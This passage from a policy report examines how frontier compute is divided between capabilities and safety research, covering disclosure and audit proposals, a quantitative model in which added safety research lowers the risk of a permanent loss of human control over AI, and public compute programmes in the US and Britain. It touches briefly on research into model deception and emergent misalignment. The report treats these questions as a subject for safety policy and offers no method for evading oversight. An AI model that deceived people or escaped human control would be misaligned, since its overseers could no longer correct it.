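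The definition of capabilities research is deliberately broad, covering any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. Weak-to-strong generalization might well count, since its method gets better performance out of a large model. "Non-capabilities research" is therefore narrower than safety research as most laboratories would define it. In the example, it accounts for 4 of the 68 percentage points of compute used for research, or 5.9%, close to the figure for Anthropic's one week. If a company also counted its misuse classifiers as safety work, it could report 8% of its compute instead of 4% without changing how it uses its clusters.

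To discourage such relabelling, Dean and Larsen propose that the company describe a random sample of perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, chosen in proportion to the compute they use. A project using a tenth of that compute would have a 96% chance of being sampled, and one using a thousandth would have a 3% chance. The sample would therefore probably reveal a large model-building project in disguise, without requiring descriptions of most small experiments.

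Dean and Larsen believe that stronger auditing could limit errors to about 6% even if a company tried hard to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, the audit could easily confirm a cut from 66% to 20%, but it couldn't show whether safety research got 4% or 8%. A published split is better suited to checking a limit on capabilities research than a minimum for safety research.

They suggest that large developers first disclose the split in the safety framework that California's SB 53 already requires them to publish, and later in financial disclosures, where false statements carry legal liability. OpenAI's pledge had no such backing. If the company had been publishing its compute split in 2023, the team could have pointed to the shortfall after a few weeks, instead of leaving former staff to describe it anonymously.

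### Gan's model: who should give up the compute

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks who should get less compute if safety research is to get more. The question comes from earlier proposals to reserve resources for safety. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety research, and in 2024 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

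Gan models an 18-month "takeoff", from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts. The laboratory starts by using 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers. Additional safety compute can come from the customer share or the capability share. Taking it from capability research slows progress less than proportionally. Halving that share lengthens the takeoff by only about four months, partly because the laboratory keeps adding chips.

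The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. At any moment the danger is

(risk of operating at this level of capability + risk of advancing further) × e^(−S),

where S is the stock of safety knowledge. Every addition of 0.69 to S halves all the danger that remains. Half of the normal rate of learning needs no dedicated compute, since a company learns something just from watching its models in use. The rest grows with the square root of the safety share, s:

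speed of learning = ½ + ½√(s ÷ 5%).

A regulator in the model limits customers' losses, in Gan's main case to 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff. This value is also proportional to the square root of their share of compute, so that share can fall from 45% to 35.2% (√(35.2 ÷ 45) ≈ 0.885). Safety research then gets 14.8% of compute instead of 5%. Nearly tripling its compute makes learning only 36% faster, but the modelled probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%.

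Better timing lowers the probability to 51% for the same loss to customers. The best schedule Gan found gives safety more than a third of all compute at first and returns it to 5% by the halfway point. This works because knowledge gained early protects against everything that comes later, and losing compute early hurts customers less because the models are not yet as useful. If the starting probability is 25% instead of 75%, the same approach lowers it to 14%. By this reasoning, the reading of OpenAI's pledge that puts most of the compute in the fourth year is the worst of the three, although Gan's takeoff starts from AI far more capable than anything OpenAI had in 2023.

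Those reductions come from taking compute only from customers. Taking a percentage point from capability research instead would reduce the danger 25% more, since it would also give safety researchers more time. But each point would delay the end of the takeoff by about three days, so customers would wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research will no longer need.

The value of those chips to customers determines which source removes more danger for each unit of service that customers lose. The table shows this ratio for each source in two cases.

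| Most compute customers can use after the takeoff | Taken from customers | Taken from capability research | Cheaper source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.084 | 0.062 | Customers |
| 45% | 0.084 | 0.111 | Capability research |

Taking compute from customers and taking it from capability research are equally good options when customers can use 63.5% of all compute after the takeoff. The compute should come from customers if that share is higher, because delay then does more harm, and from capability research if it is lower.

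### What the percentages rest on

The fall from 75% to 51% depends on the model's assumptions and is not a forecast. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which also judged that a safer regime would cut it to 40%. He treated the 40% as the effect of a 12-month pause at the beginning and set the productivity of safety research to match. In the resulting model, a year of safety work at the ordinary 5% share removes almost two thirds of all later danger. A reader who doubts that safety research works this well should expect a much smaller benefit from more compute. The baseline also assumes that safety knowledge never becomes outdated and that the danger ends with the takeoff.

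Whether customers or research are the cheaper source of compute depends partly on the share that a laboratory already spends on capability research. Above 64%, research is always cheaper in the main case. Gan cites Anthropic's registration statement, in which paying customers accounted for at most 27% of compute spending in the first half of 2026. The remaining share, at least 73%, includes free users and the company's internal use, so it does not establish that Anthropic's research share is above 64%. OpenAI's research share was about half in 2025, which is below that level.

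The threshold depends even more on how customer services are valued. If customers' benefit follows a fourth root, which levels off faster than a square root, the threshold rises to 240%. No share can exceed 100%, so the compute should then always come from capability research. If the benefit follows a three-quarter power, which levels off more slowly, the threshold falls to 43% and the compute should come from customer services in both of the table's cases. Gan presents the curve as a choice about how to value services, not as a measurement.

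He also asks what happens if a regulator has to fix the shares before knowing how safety research works. In most of the scenarios he tried, fixed shares did almost as well as shares chosen with full knowledge. The exception was when safety research also made models more capable. In the main case, not knowing about this effect could leave the probability of catastrophe 5.9 percentage points higher than necessary. The same overlap between safety and capabilities research makes Dean and Larsen's categories hard to apply.

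In Gan's model, safety knowledge grows with the share of compute, whoever uses it and whatever they run, so an hour spent on a useless experiment adds as much as an hour that reveals emergent misalignment. This simplification matters particularly for choosing between quotas and discretion. Gan also assumes that a regulator can observe and enforce the shares, and that the laboratory has no aims of its own, although OpenAI's managers clearly had some when they turned down flex requests.

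### Six weeks without a pretraining run

Anthropic provided a partial test in November 2026. In September, its chief executive had published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which called for slower gains in capability so that work on preventing risks could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, proposed legislation and listed steps that Anthropic was already taking. The company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. OpenAI's leaders wrote the same day that they had taken a similar step with their next flagship model, according to *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026).

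Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff from model-building teams to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, were following. That is at least four times the size of the Superalignment team when OpenAI disbanded it.

It is much less clear where the compute went. Neither Nolan nor Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, mentions any transfer of GPUs to safety research. Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei expected it to make up some of the lost time, though "far from all" of it. A commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong forum post, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), wondered whether Anthropic would use the time and compute for post-training,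 the later stages of a model's development. Another thought a whistleblower would expose such a public deception. A published compute split of the kind Dean and Larsen propose would have shown where the compute went without a whistleblower.

The amount of compute could be very large. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic was using 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If the postponed run would have used a tenth of that, which is only a guess, the six weeks freed 120 million GPU-hours. EleutherAI trained the whole Pythia family, including the repeat, with less than 0.5% as many GPU-hours, although on older chips.

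Other uses would quickly absorb that much capacity unless someone reserved it. Gan's paper quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it allocates among research, model development, customers and internal use, and notes that demand has usually exceeded supply. The reassigned staff presumably have their own budgets, so safety research probably gained some compute when they moved. But staff do not automatically get GPUs when they join a team, as the Superalignment team found.

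In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a response from the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) estimates that the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The delay is short because research and development continue. Epoch AI's figures support this, since postponing a final run doesn't affect most of a company's research compute if the company keeps experimenting. Lifland would rather limit the compute for AI research and development directly. The postponement may still help safety researchers more than it slows capabilities, because the new staff get six weeks to work before the next model begins training.

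### Quotas and discretion

A fixed share of compute would have helped the Superalignment team. The team had a public promise and a well-known leader, but its compute still depended on managers who reviewed budgets every quarter and could refuse requests between reviews. When the leader lost his influence, nothing else protected the budget. A clear rule setting the team's share would have made each refusal a visible breach. The rule would have to state the yearly amount, whether that amount grows with the company, and whether an hour on an old chip counts the same as an hour on a new one.

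The main drawback of a quota is that it encourages companies to do whatever counts towards it. A company that must give 20% of its compute to safety research can reclassify existing projects as safety work, and many of them could reasonably be counted that way. For example, training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell. Dean and Larsen's strict definition prevents much of this reclassification, but it also excludes useful safety work that happens to improve the product, so a company held to a quota under that definition might neglect such work.

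A quota can also reward using compute for its own sake. If a team has to use a fifth of a laboratory's capacity, a few enormous runs are the easiest way to do it, and the later sparse autoencoders suggest that large runs can happen before small tests have shown whether the method is useful. The accidental run behind grokking may have taken 120 GPU-hours, and one of the fine-tuning runs that revealed emergent misalignment perhaps cost $45, both too little to show up in a company's published percentages.

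Discretionary access to spare compute suits small, unplanned experiments, but unlike a fixed share, it depends on the goodwill of whoever controls the surplus. Managers may also worry about waste, although the evidence that too much slack reduces innovation rests on a few extreme cases. A researcher's personal allowance will never be large enough for a project on the scale of Gemma Scope.

A laboratory could use both, guaranteeing its safety team an audited minimum of compute and letting researchers spend part of it without approval. The discretionary part would be cheap. If OpenAI had given each of the team's 25 remaining members 20 GPUs to use as they liked for a year, the total would have been about 4.4 million GPU-hours. At $2 an hour, that would have cost less than $9 million, or under 0.2 per cent of what the company spent on research compute in 2024.

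## The US National AI Research Resource

A company's internal quota helps only the researchers who work there. The main American effort to supply compute to researchers elsewhere is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a public programme that gives them time on federally funded supercomputers and on services that companies donate. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds much of the country's university research, has led it as a pilot since January 2024. The pilot has supported about 900 research teams and educators, but the main federal machines it uses have about a thousandth of OpenAI's computing power.

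### From research cloud to pilot

In March 2020 John Etchemendy and Fei-Fei Li, who directed Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, called for a "national research cloud". They feared that universities would drop out of leading AI research because companies had most of the hardware and data. Congress took up the idea in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021 as part of an annual defence bill. The act directed NSF and the White House science office to form a task force to plan the cloud.

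In its final report in January 2023, the task force asked for $2.6 billion over six years. About $2.25 billion of that would buy computing, data and other resources, in instalments of $750 million every two years. A single operating body would connect many providers' machines through one portal, at a cost of $55 to $65 million a year. The task force also wanted at least one machine that could train a model with a trillion parameters, nearly six times as many as GPT-3 has.

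Congress has not funded that plan. The pilot came instead from an executive order President Biden signed in October 2023 and relied on existing machines and donations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but an NSF spokesman told FedScoop that the pilot was still running.

The CREATE AI Act would establish NAIRR in law. The House Science Committee approved a first version in September 2024, as Axios (2024) reported, but it did not pass before that Congress ended. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Don Beyer, a Democrat, reintroduced it in the House the following year, and the committee approved it 29 to 0 in June 2026. A Senate version has been in committee since 29 April 2026, according to BillTrack50's *CREATE AI Act* (2026). Neither chamber appears to have held a full vote since. Even if the bill passes, Congress would normally have to fund NAIRR separately.

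NSF has started building a permanent programme without waiting for the law. On 1 September 2026 it awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will run a NAIRR operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The centre's tasks include building the single portal, supporting users and taking over functions from the pilot (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). The award can't pay for research or new machines, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. The award averages $7 million a year, roughly an eighth of what the task force wanted for the operating body alone.

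More hardware may come from the regional hubs that NSF announced on 4 August 2026. This $100 million programme brings together state governments, universities, companies and philanthropists to expand access to compute in their regions. Bennet (2026), in *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*, reports that NSF will support ten hubs at first, or $10 million each on average. Part of that must pay for training people to use the machines.

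### Accounting for every GPU-hour

To apply for NAIRR time, a researcher needs a project with an AI component and an eligible organization in the United States. US citizenship is rarely necessary, but an institutional email address is. Michael and Middelkoop (2025), in *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, set out what happens next:

1. The researcher writes a proposal of up to three pages on the scientific goal, the hours needed, the support required and the team.
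2. At least two reviewers assess it, in rounds held about once a month.
3. A committee matches the successful proposals to machines, and may change the number of hours or the machine.
4. The researcher hears within three months, then waits another one to three weeks for access.
5. The researcher has 12 months to use the hours, and must report on progress and share the results openly.

The hours come without money for salaries, and the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that applicants should already have funding for the research itself. Neel Nanda would probably not have qualified when he worked out grokking in 2022, because he belonged to no institution. EleutherAI's scattered volunteers would have had the same trouble in 2021, although the group now supplies software to the pilot.

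Reviewers pay close attention to the arithmetic. Michael and Middelkoop compare reviewing to grading a maths problem and give examples of good and bad answers. In one they call excellent, the applicants know from earlier work that one training run takes about 500 hours on an A100. They plan 200 runs, which would take 100,000 A100-hours. They put half the runs on A100s, for 50,000 hours, and the other half on a different kind of chip that they expect to be twice as fast, for 25,000 hours.

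A weaker proposal requests 18,000 hours on four-GPU machines, or 72,000 GPU-hours. But the experiments it cites as a guide add up to 5,600 GPU-hours at most. The applicants might have had a good reason to request 13 times as much, but they did not give one.

This is a sensible way to ration a scarce resource, but it favours people who already know what they will run. No reviewer could have approved hours for the grokking run, because nobody intended it to last for days. The process is also a slow way to follow up a surprise. A student who notices something odd on 16 April has just missed that month's review. If she applies by 15 May, she may not hear until mid-August or get access to a machine until early September. She could start sooner if she had spare hours in an existing allocation, since the programme reviews projects rather than individual jobs.

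According to a copy of the call on the grants website Granted AI, NAIRR may cut the allocation of a project that is slow to use it. The rule frees computing hours for other projects, but it also discourages researchers from saving some of their hours in case they find something unexpected.

The pilot has since added "start-up" projects, which are easier to apply for. Researchers fill in an online form and can attach a single page, and NAIRR reviews the application within two weeks. Each project lasts up to three months on one machine, with a capped number of hours. The stated purpose is to help researchers test their software and estimate what a full project would need, but they still have some room to try things out.

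### Small allocations with few questions

Many of the machines in the pilot are also part of ACCESS, the NSF programme that shares national computing systems among all the sciences. ACCESS's *Project Types* describes the programme's four tiers. The first three give researchers credits to exchange for time on a machine of their choice.

The hours in the table are rough conversions from credits. Jetstream2, a research cloud at Indiana University, charges 32 units an hour for half an A100, so a whole one should use 64. If one credit equals one unit, 400,000 credits cover 6,250 A100 hours.

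| Tier | Written request | Review | Credits | Approximate A100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explore | Short overview | Check of eligibility and suitability | 400,000 | 6,000 |
| Discover | One page | Check of eligibility and suitability | 1.5 million | 23,000 |
| Accelerate | Up to three pages | Panel judges merit | 3 million | 47,000 |
| Maximize | Up to ten pages | Panel judges merit, every six months | Set case by case | Set case by case |

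Explore and Discover come closest to discretionary compute because no panel has to find the idea promising and, according to ACCESS's *Credit Exchange and Calculator*, researchers need not choose a machine in advance. They must still summarize their plans, and they get only half the credits at the start. Even so, the first half of an Explore award would cover about 3,100 A100-hours. That is 26 times the 120 GPU-hours that the forgotten grokking run may have used, and enough to repeat the last 7% of training for Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter model.

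A Discover award requires one page of writing and provides about two thirds of the compute that an academic with four GPUs has in a year. It may therefore be more useful for unplanned experiments than a much larger NAIRR allocation.

Most supercomputers stop each job at a time limit, commonly about two days, which would cut short a five-day run like the one that led to the discovery of grokking. A virtual machine on a cloud such as Jetstream2 keeps running until someone turns it off or the credits run out. Forgetting to turn it off usually just wastes credits, but it could also lead to a similar accidental discovery.

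ACCESS can be generous with small awards because many researchers never use them. *A Workload Analysis of NSF's Innovative HPC Resources Using XDMoD* (2018) examined awards under XSEDE, the predecessor of ACCESS. In computer and information science, 1,194 of 2,269 allocations went completely unused, compared with 785 of 4,039 in mathematics and physical sciences. An allocation only gives permission to run jobs. If its owner submits none, the scheduler runs someone else's, so an unused allocation need not leave a machine idle. A centre can therefore give small allocations to many people without tying up much computing time, as long as they don't all submit jobs at once.

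The large tier has not always been short of hours either. In late 2024, ACCESS (2024) awarded more than 4 million GPU-hours to 90 Maximize projects, which received 90% of what they requested on average, and still had room for more. By contrast, in the pilot's first round earlier that year, about 50 projects received good reviews but there were only enough resources for 35, according to FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource*.

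ACCESS may change soon. Its current NSF award ends in 2027, and the new operations centre is working out how the permanent NAIRR will run. If the centre requires everyone to submit NAIRR's three-page proposal, researchers will lose the easiest way to get a few thousand compute hours without a detailed plan.

### How much of the pilot concerns safety

According to Dillon (2024), the pilot's first call, in January 2024, sought projects on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, including ways of testing and evaluating AI systems. The 35 projects chosen that May included work on language model safety and synthetic data for privacy, as well as a model for aquatic sciences and the use of AI to identify agricultural pests.

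By September 2025, safety had become part of one of six focus areas. That area also covers interpretability, security, trust and "AI methods that enable scientific discovery", so it can include a project on protein folding as easily as one on deception. NSF does not appear to have published the share of projects that concern safety, and counting projects by focus area would not reveal it. Someone could estimate the share from the project titles and abstracts that NAIRR posts online, though whether a project concerns safety would often be arguable.

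One NAIRR pilot project evaluates language models that have been compressed to run on less hardware. NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* describes the project as a first step that could encourage other researchers to use compressed models. Safety researchers could benefit too, since academics may have to compress the largest open models to study them at all. The article also mentions pilot projects on detecting deepfakes and on AI safety more generally.

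The official announcements describe these projects' aims much more fully than their findings. No discovery comparable to grokking or emergent misalignment is known to have come from the pilot. That is weak evidence of failure, since the pilot is less than three years old and a safety finding may appear in a paper that mentions NAIRR only in its acknowledgements. Every project must file a final report, so NSF could make the results much easier to judge by publishing those reports together.

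Other allocations show what the hours are mostly used for. Chinmay Hegde's group at New York University received 50,000 GPU-hours to improve AI vision models, according to NYU Tandon. David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry, received 5,000 hours to model antibodies and other proteins. Two Stanford projects described by Stanford HAI concern robots and the monitoring of intensive-care patients. Much of this work is valuable, and NAIRR was always meant to support more than safety research. But a programme this broad can grow a great deal without giving safety researchers much more compute, which is one argument for reserving some for them, as Britain has done.

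### Studying a large model from a laptop

A separate NSF project addresses a memory problem that GPU-hours alone do not solve. Researchers who want to study the internals of a very large open model need enough GPU memory to hold it, even if they run it for only a few minutes. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. Holding them takes at least eleven GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and in practice usually sixteen.

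The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) keeps such models loaded on shared hardware and lets researchers experiment on them remotely. NSF gave the project $9 million in 2024. David Bau of Northeastern University leads it, and it uses GPUs at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. A request works like this:

1. On an ordinary computer, the researcher opens an outline of the model in NNsight, a free software library from the same team. The outline shows the layers but contains no weights.
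2. The researcher writes a short program that reads or changes the model's internal activity. It might copy the activations at layer 60, add a direction to them and record how the answer changes.
3. NNsight sends these instructions to NDIF instead of running them locally.
4. NDIF runs the text through the loaded model and carries out the instructions at the chosen layers.
5. The researcher gets back only the values that the program asked to keep.

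The last step saves a lot of data transfer. Llama 3.1's largest version has 126 layers, each with 16,384 activations per token. At two bytes each, the activations for a thousand tokens take up about 4 gigabytes, while those for one token at one layer take up only 32 kilobytes. If a researcher needs only an average or a probe's score, the program can compute it on the server and return a single number.

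Sharing also avoids much of the waste that researchers have measured on university clusters. Suppose someone reserves sixteen GPUs for an eight-hour day of interactive work but runs the model for only 5% of that time. They use about 6 of the 128 GPU-hours they reserved. While one person is thinking or fixing a bug, NDIF can use the same copy of the model for others. In this example, up to twenty people could share it if their requests never overlapped, and fewer could share it with short waits.

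NDIF suits exploratory work because a researcher can try an idea without writing a proposal for it. A 2025 study by Nikhil Prakash, Bau and colleagues used these tools to examine how language models track what different people believe. The researchers gave Llama models stories in which, for example, one character fills a bottle with beer and another, who may not have been watching, fills a cup with coffee. They then asked what one character thought a container held. They found that the models tag each character, object and drink by order of appearance and look up those tags when answering the question. This mechanism is of some interest for safety because a model that can represent someone's false belief has part of what it would need to deceive them.

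That example comes from people connected to the project, and a better test of NDIF would be how many findings come from groups with no connection to it. Users can study only the models that NDIF chooses to host, and they can't retrain those models because everyone shares one copy of each, so retraining would change it for other users. Betley's experiment on GPT-4o would have been impossible on NDIF because OpenAI has never released that model's weights.

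### A thousandth of one company's compute

The most common criticism of NAIRR is that it is tiny beside industry. Dahan, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*, list the federal machines that were available in January 2026. Their conventional GPUs add up as follows, with H100-equivalents worked out from Nvidia's published peak speeds:

| GPU | Number | H100-equivalents |
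|---|---|---|
| H100 and Grace Hopper | 1,360 | 1,360 |
| A100 | 872 | 275 |
| A40 | 400 | 60 |
| V100 | 472 | 60 |
| RTX 5000 | 360 | 30 |
| Total | 3,464 | about 1,790 |

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, nearly a thousand times the NAIRR figure. The NAIRR figure leaves out donated services, specialized AI chips and machines at the Department of Energy's laboratories, but it counts each included machine in full, even though NAIRR shares them with thousands of researchers in other fields. If the 900 teams split the NAIRR GPUs counted here and shared them with no one else, each would have about four at a time, equivalent to two H100s.

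The Texas centre has planned a supercomputer called Horizon with about 4,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs. This would multiply the total several times, but OpenAI's 2025 fleet would still be more than a hundred times as large, and it has presumably grown since.

Whether this matters depends on the experiment. Nobody could train a competitor to GPT-4o on these machines, and the task force's hope of a public model with a trillion parameters looks unlikely to be met. But many safety findings needed very little compute. Hegde's 50,000 GPU-hours would cover about 150,000 of the 20-minute runs in which Turner's group produced emergent misalignment. They are also about a third of what Google used for Gemma Scope, so three or four groups with as many hours could pool them to attempt a project of that size. This much public compute is most useful for fine-tuning and studying models that someone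 else has paid to train, which leaves academics dependent on companies that publish weights.

### Dependence on cloud companies

Some critics object more to who supplies NAIRR than to its size. In 2021 the AI Now Institute and Data & Society, two organizations that study technology's effects on society, argued that a national resource built on commercial clouds would strengthen the companies whose dominance it was meant to offset. Students would learn one company's tools, laboratories would write software around them, and public money would go to the same few firms once the free credits ran out. The critics also questioned whether wider access to compute would make AI more democratic, since companies would still control the technology.

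A more specific worry for safety research is that someone looking for flaws in a company's model may depend on access donated by that company, since Anthropic and OpenAI both give the pilot access to their models. Each provider also has a representative on the committee that matches projects to machines. Under a newer scheme called Deep Partnerships, companies work closely with selected projects, on terms that vary by company.

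The pilot has some protection against this. Independent reviewers judge a proposal before the matching committee sees it, and applicants who want only government machines can ask to stay hidden from the private partners. Software written for common tools such as PyTorch also moves fairly easily between clouds. Perhaps the pilot's best protection is that it could carry on without any single donor. In one of the larger gifts, the cloud company Voltage Park promised one million H100 GPU-hours, according to NSF. The 1,360 H100-class GPUs on the federal machines supply that many hours in about a month, and OpenAI's fleet supplies them in about 35 minutes.

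There is better evidence that donated compute is unreliable. Michael and Middelkoop's list from September 2025 marks the contributions of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Nvidia's cloud service as "on pause", and all three were still paused in January 2026. The slides give no reason. A team midway through a year-long project can plan on using a machine the government has already bought, but a new applicant who needed one of those three clouds had to find another resource. Donated credits resemble preemptible compute in this respect, except that the interruption affects a whole programme and can last for months.

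Replacing the donations with purchases would cost a lot, and the pilot needed donors because NSF has received much less than $2.6 billion. In 2021, a Stanford group published its own plan for a national resource. It recommended starting with commercial clouds, because they were available immediately, while building public machines that would be cheaper in the long run. The pilot has done something similar with much less money.

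### Who uses the national machines

NAIRR's founders wanted it to reach beyond the richest universities. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that use of national computing resources remains concentrated at R1 universities, the official category for those with the most research activity. Their researchers made up about 71% of users from 2014 to 2023 and used roughly three quarters of the computing time.

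Those figures mostly predate NAIRR, and they should be compared with the share of researchers in this field who work at R1 universities. That share is large, so 71% could be close to what a system equally open to everyone would produce. ACCESS reports that it had served 2,082 institutions by June 2026. But an institution counts as served even if it has only one user, so this number can rise without much change in who gets the hours.

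Allen and Taufer plausibly attribute the concentration to the time and support that applying takes, which smaller universities lack. A researcher with a heavy teaching load has to learn how the machines work, run test jobs and write up the calculations before getting any hours on them. NAIRR also expects applicants to have money for the research, which has become harder to get. In the 2025 financial year, NSF made about 20% fewer new grants, and the share of proposals it funded fell from 26% to 19%. Researchers without a grant may therefore be unable to get free compute either, which would widen the compute divide between universities as well as between universities and industry.

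Computer scientists have historically received little of the available computing time. In the XSEDE data, computer and information science received about 4% of the units allocated across five broad disciplines, compared with 49% for mathematics and physical sciences. Units could differ between machines, so these shares are approximate. The data also come from a period when few people needed GPUs for AI. ACCESS reports that AI-related activity among its projects has risen by 900% since September 2022, but much of that is probably chemists and biologists using AI in their own fields.

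The free Landsat images described earlier brought in newcomers partly because anyone could download one without explaining what it was for. NAIRR provides free compute but still requires an application, so it may do less to bring in people and questions from outside the established universities. The Explore tier and NDIF are closer to the Landsat model. If the operations centre records which kind of access each new user started with, it could find out whether the easier routes bring in different people.

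## Compute reserved for safety research in Britain and by a US charity

In the American pilot, researchers who study deceptive models compete for computing hours with researchers who design antibodies or identify farm pests. By contrast, the British government and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US charity, have set some compute aside for safety researchers outside the large laboratories. Nvidia promised much more in October 2026.

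### Britain's public machines

The AI Research Resource (AIRR) gives British researchers and small companies free time on supercomputers. Its largest machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, according to the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. Each chip includes an H100-generation GPU, so Isambard-AI alone has about three times the computing power of the main federal machines in the US pilot. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 320 times as much computing power as Isambard-AI has.

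Cambridge runs two companion machines, Dawn, which has 1,024 Intel GPUs, and the newer Zenith. *UK Gov't to invest £36 million to increase Cambridge supercomputer's capacity* (w.media, 2026) reported that the government expected a £36 million upgrade with AMD chips to multiply Cambridge's capacity by six, and Zenith appears to be the result. The science department, DSIT (2026), has committed more than £1 billion to expanding AIRR at least twentyfold by 2030.

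Safety research was part of Isambard-AI's original purpose. Its project description says the government's grant would support research on "frontier risk mitigation, particularly AI safety", along with work by universities and non-profits. Slides from a *DRI Cybersecurity Workshop* (2024) list the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI), among those with a share of its capacity. The others are the University of Bristol, the National Composites Centre, which houses the machine, and the government's allocation schemes.

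The slides give no percentage for AISI, and there seems to be no official figure. Even a small share would be useful, since 1% of Isambard-AI is about 480,000 GPU-hours a year, more than twice what EleutherAI used to train GPT-NeoX-20B.

AISI lends some of its compute to outsiders. Geodesic Research, which relies on philanthropy, used Isambard-AI for *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026). Midtraining comes between pretraining and the final fine-tuning, and some researchers hope to shape a model's later behaviour by adding suitable text at that stage. According to the acknowledgements, the work was "made possible only by" AISI's grant of access. That may be literally true, because midtraining usually takes far more compute than the fine-tuning runs that revealed emergent misalignment.

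Everyone else applies through AIRR's general routes. Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* describes three:

| Route | GPU-hours | Time limit | Open to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Up to 10,000 | 3 months | Researchers in universities, companies and other UK organizations |
| Rapid Access | Up to 20,000 | 3 months | Small and medium-sized UK companies |
| Open Access | 50,000 to 1.4 million | 6 or 12 months | Projects that fit the government's "AI for Science" priorities |

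A full Gateway award would keep between four and five GPUs running for three months. An academic with four GPUs already has nearly that many, though probably slower ones. The largest Open Access award would be enough to train the whole Pythia family twice. But UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity* prioritised materials, nuclear fusion, medicine, engineering biology, quantum technologies and AI-driven discovery, so a safety researcher would have had to present an alignment project as work in one of these fields. The call closed on 17 July 2026.

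### The Alignment Project

AISI runs a separate fund, the Alignment Project, which combines cash with compute. It opened on 30 July 2025 with £15 million and offered grants of £50,000 to £1 million. Amazon Web Services (AWS) added as much as £5 million in cloud credits. OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined in February 2026, bringing the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* lists sixteen funders, including Anthropic, Schmidt Sciences and public bodies in Canada and Australia.

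The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, fewer than one in thirteen of all applications. If all £27 million went to those 60, the average award was about £450,000.

The AWS credits are worth about $6.7 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used for its contribution. At $2 an hour they would buy 3.3 million GPU-hours, or about 56,000 for each project, though large cloud companies often charge more. Some projects will need far less. Two of the three that AISI described start from theory. Economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, and Stanford researchers are testing a training method whose outcome should follow a known probability distribution. The third, Scientist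 AI from Yoshua Bengio's non-profit LawZero, pairs a component that proposes hypotheses with one that checks them.

UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* sets out how a project gets its money:

1. The applicant describes the problem in up to 500 words, the deliverables in up to 500 and the budget in up to 200.
2. AISI judges whether the idea is relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team can deliver it.
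3. Shortlisted applicants spend four weeks improving the proposal with a "research sponsor" assigned to them.
4. A panel that excludes the sponsor assesses the result. Each funder may also score it by its own criteria.
5. AISI normally pays a month in arrears, after the team reports on its milestones.

The form is shorter than a NAIRR proposal, and the fund, unlike NAIRR, can pay salaries. The guidance mentions independent researchers once, but the eligibility rules require a university, non-profit or company.

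Few results have appeared so far. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, published in September 2026, acknowledges grants from the Alignment Project and from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. AISI announced the awards only in February, so the small number of results is weak evidence about the quality of the work. The fund's future is a bigger concern. In February AISI promised a second round for the summer, but by August it said on its website that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

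### Nvidia's $250 million

On 14 October 2026 Nvidia pledged compute worth $50 million a year for five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. The researchers will receive capacity on the machines of Nvidia's cloud partners in Britain, not cash. The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026) names the Oxford-led BOLD lab, the SOFAIR project at University College London (UCL), and Imperial College London as beneficiaries.

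At $2 an hour, $50 million would buy 25 million GPU-hours a year, about half of what Isambard-AI can supply. If prices are 30% higher, it would buy 19 million. Nvidia has not said how it will value an hour, and the pledge would provide fewer hours at list prices than at the prices large customers pay.

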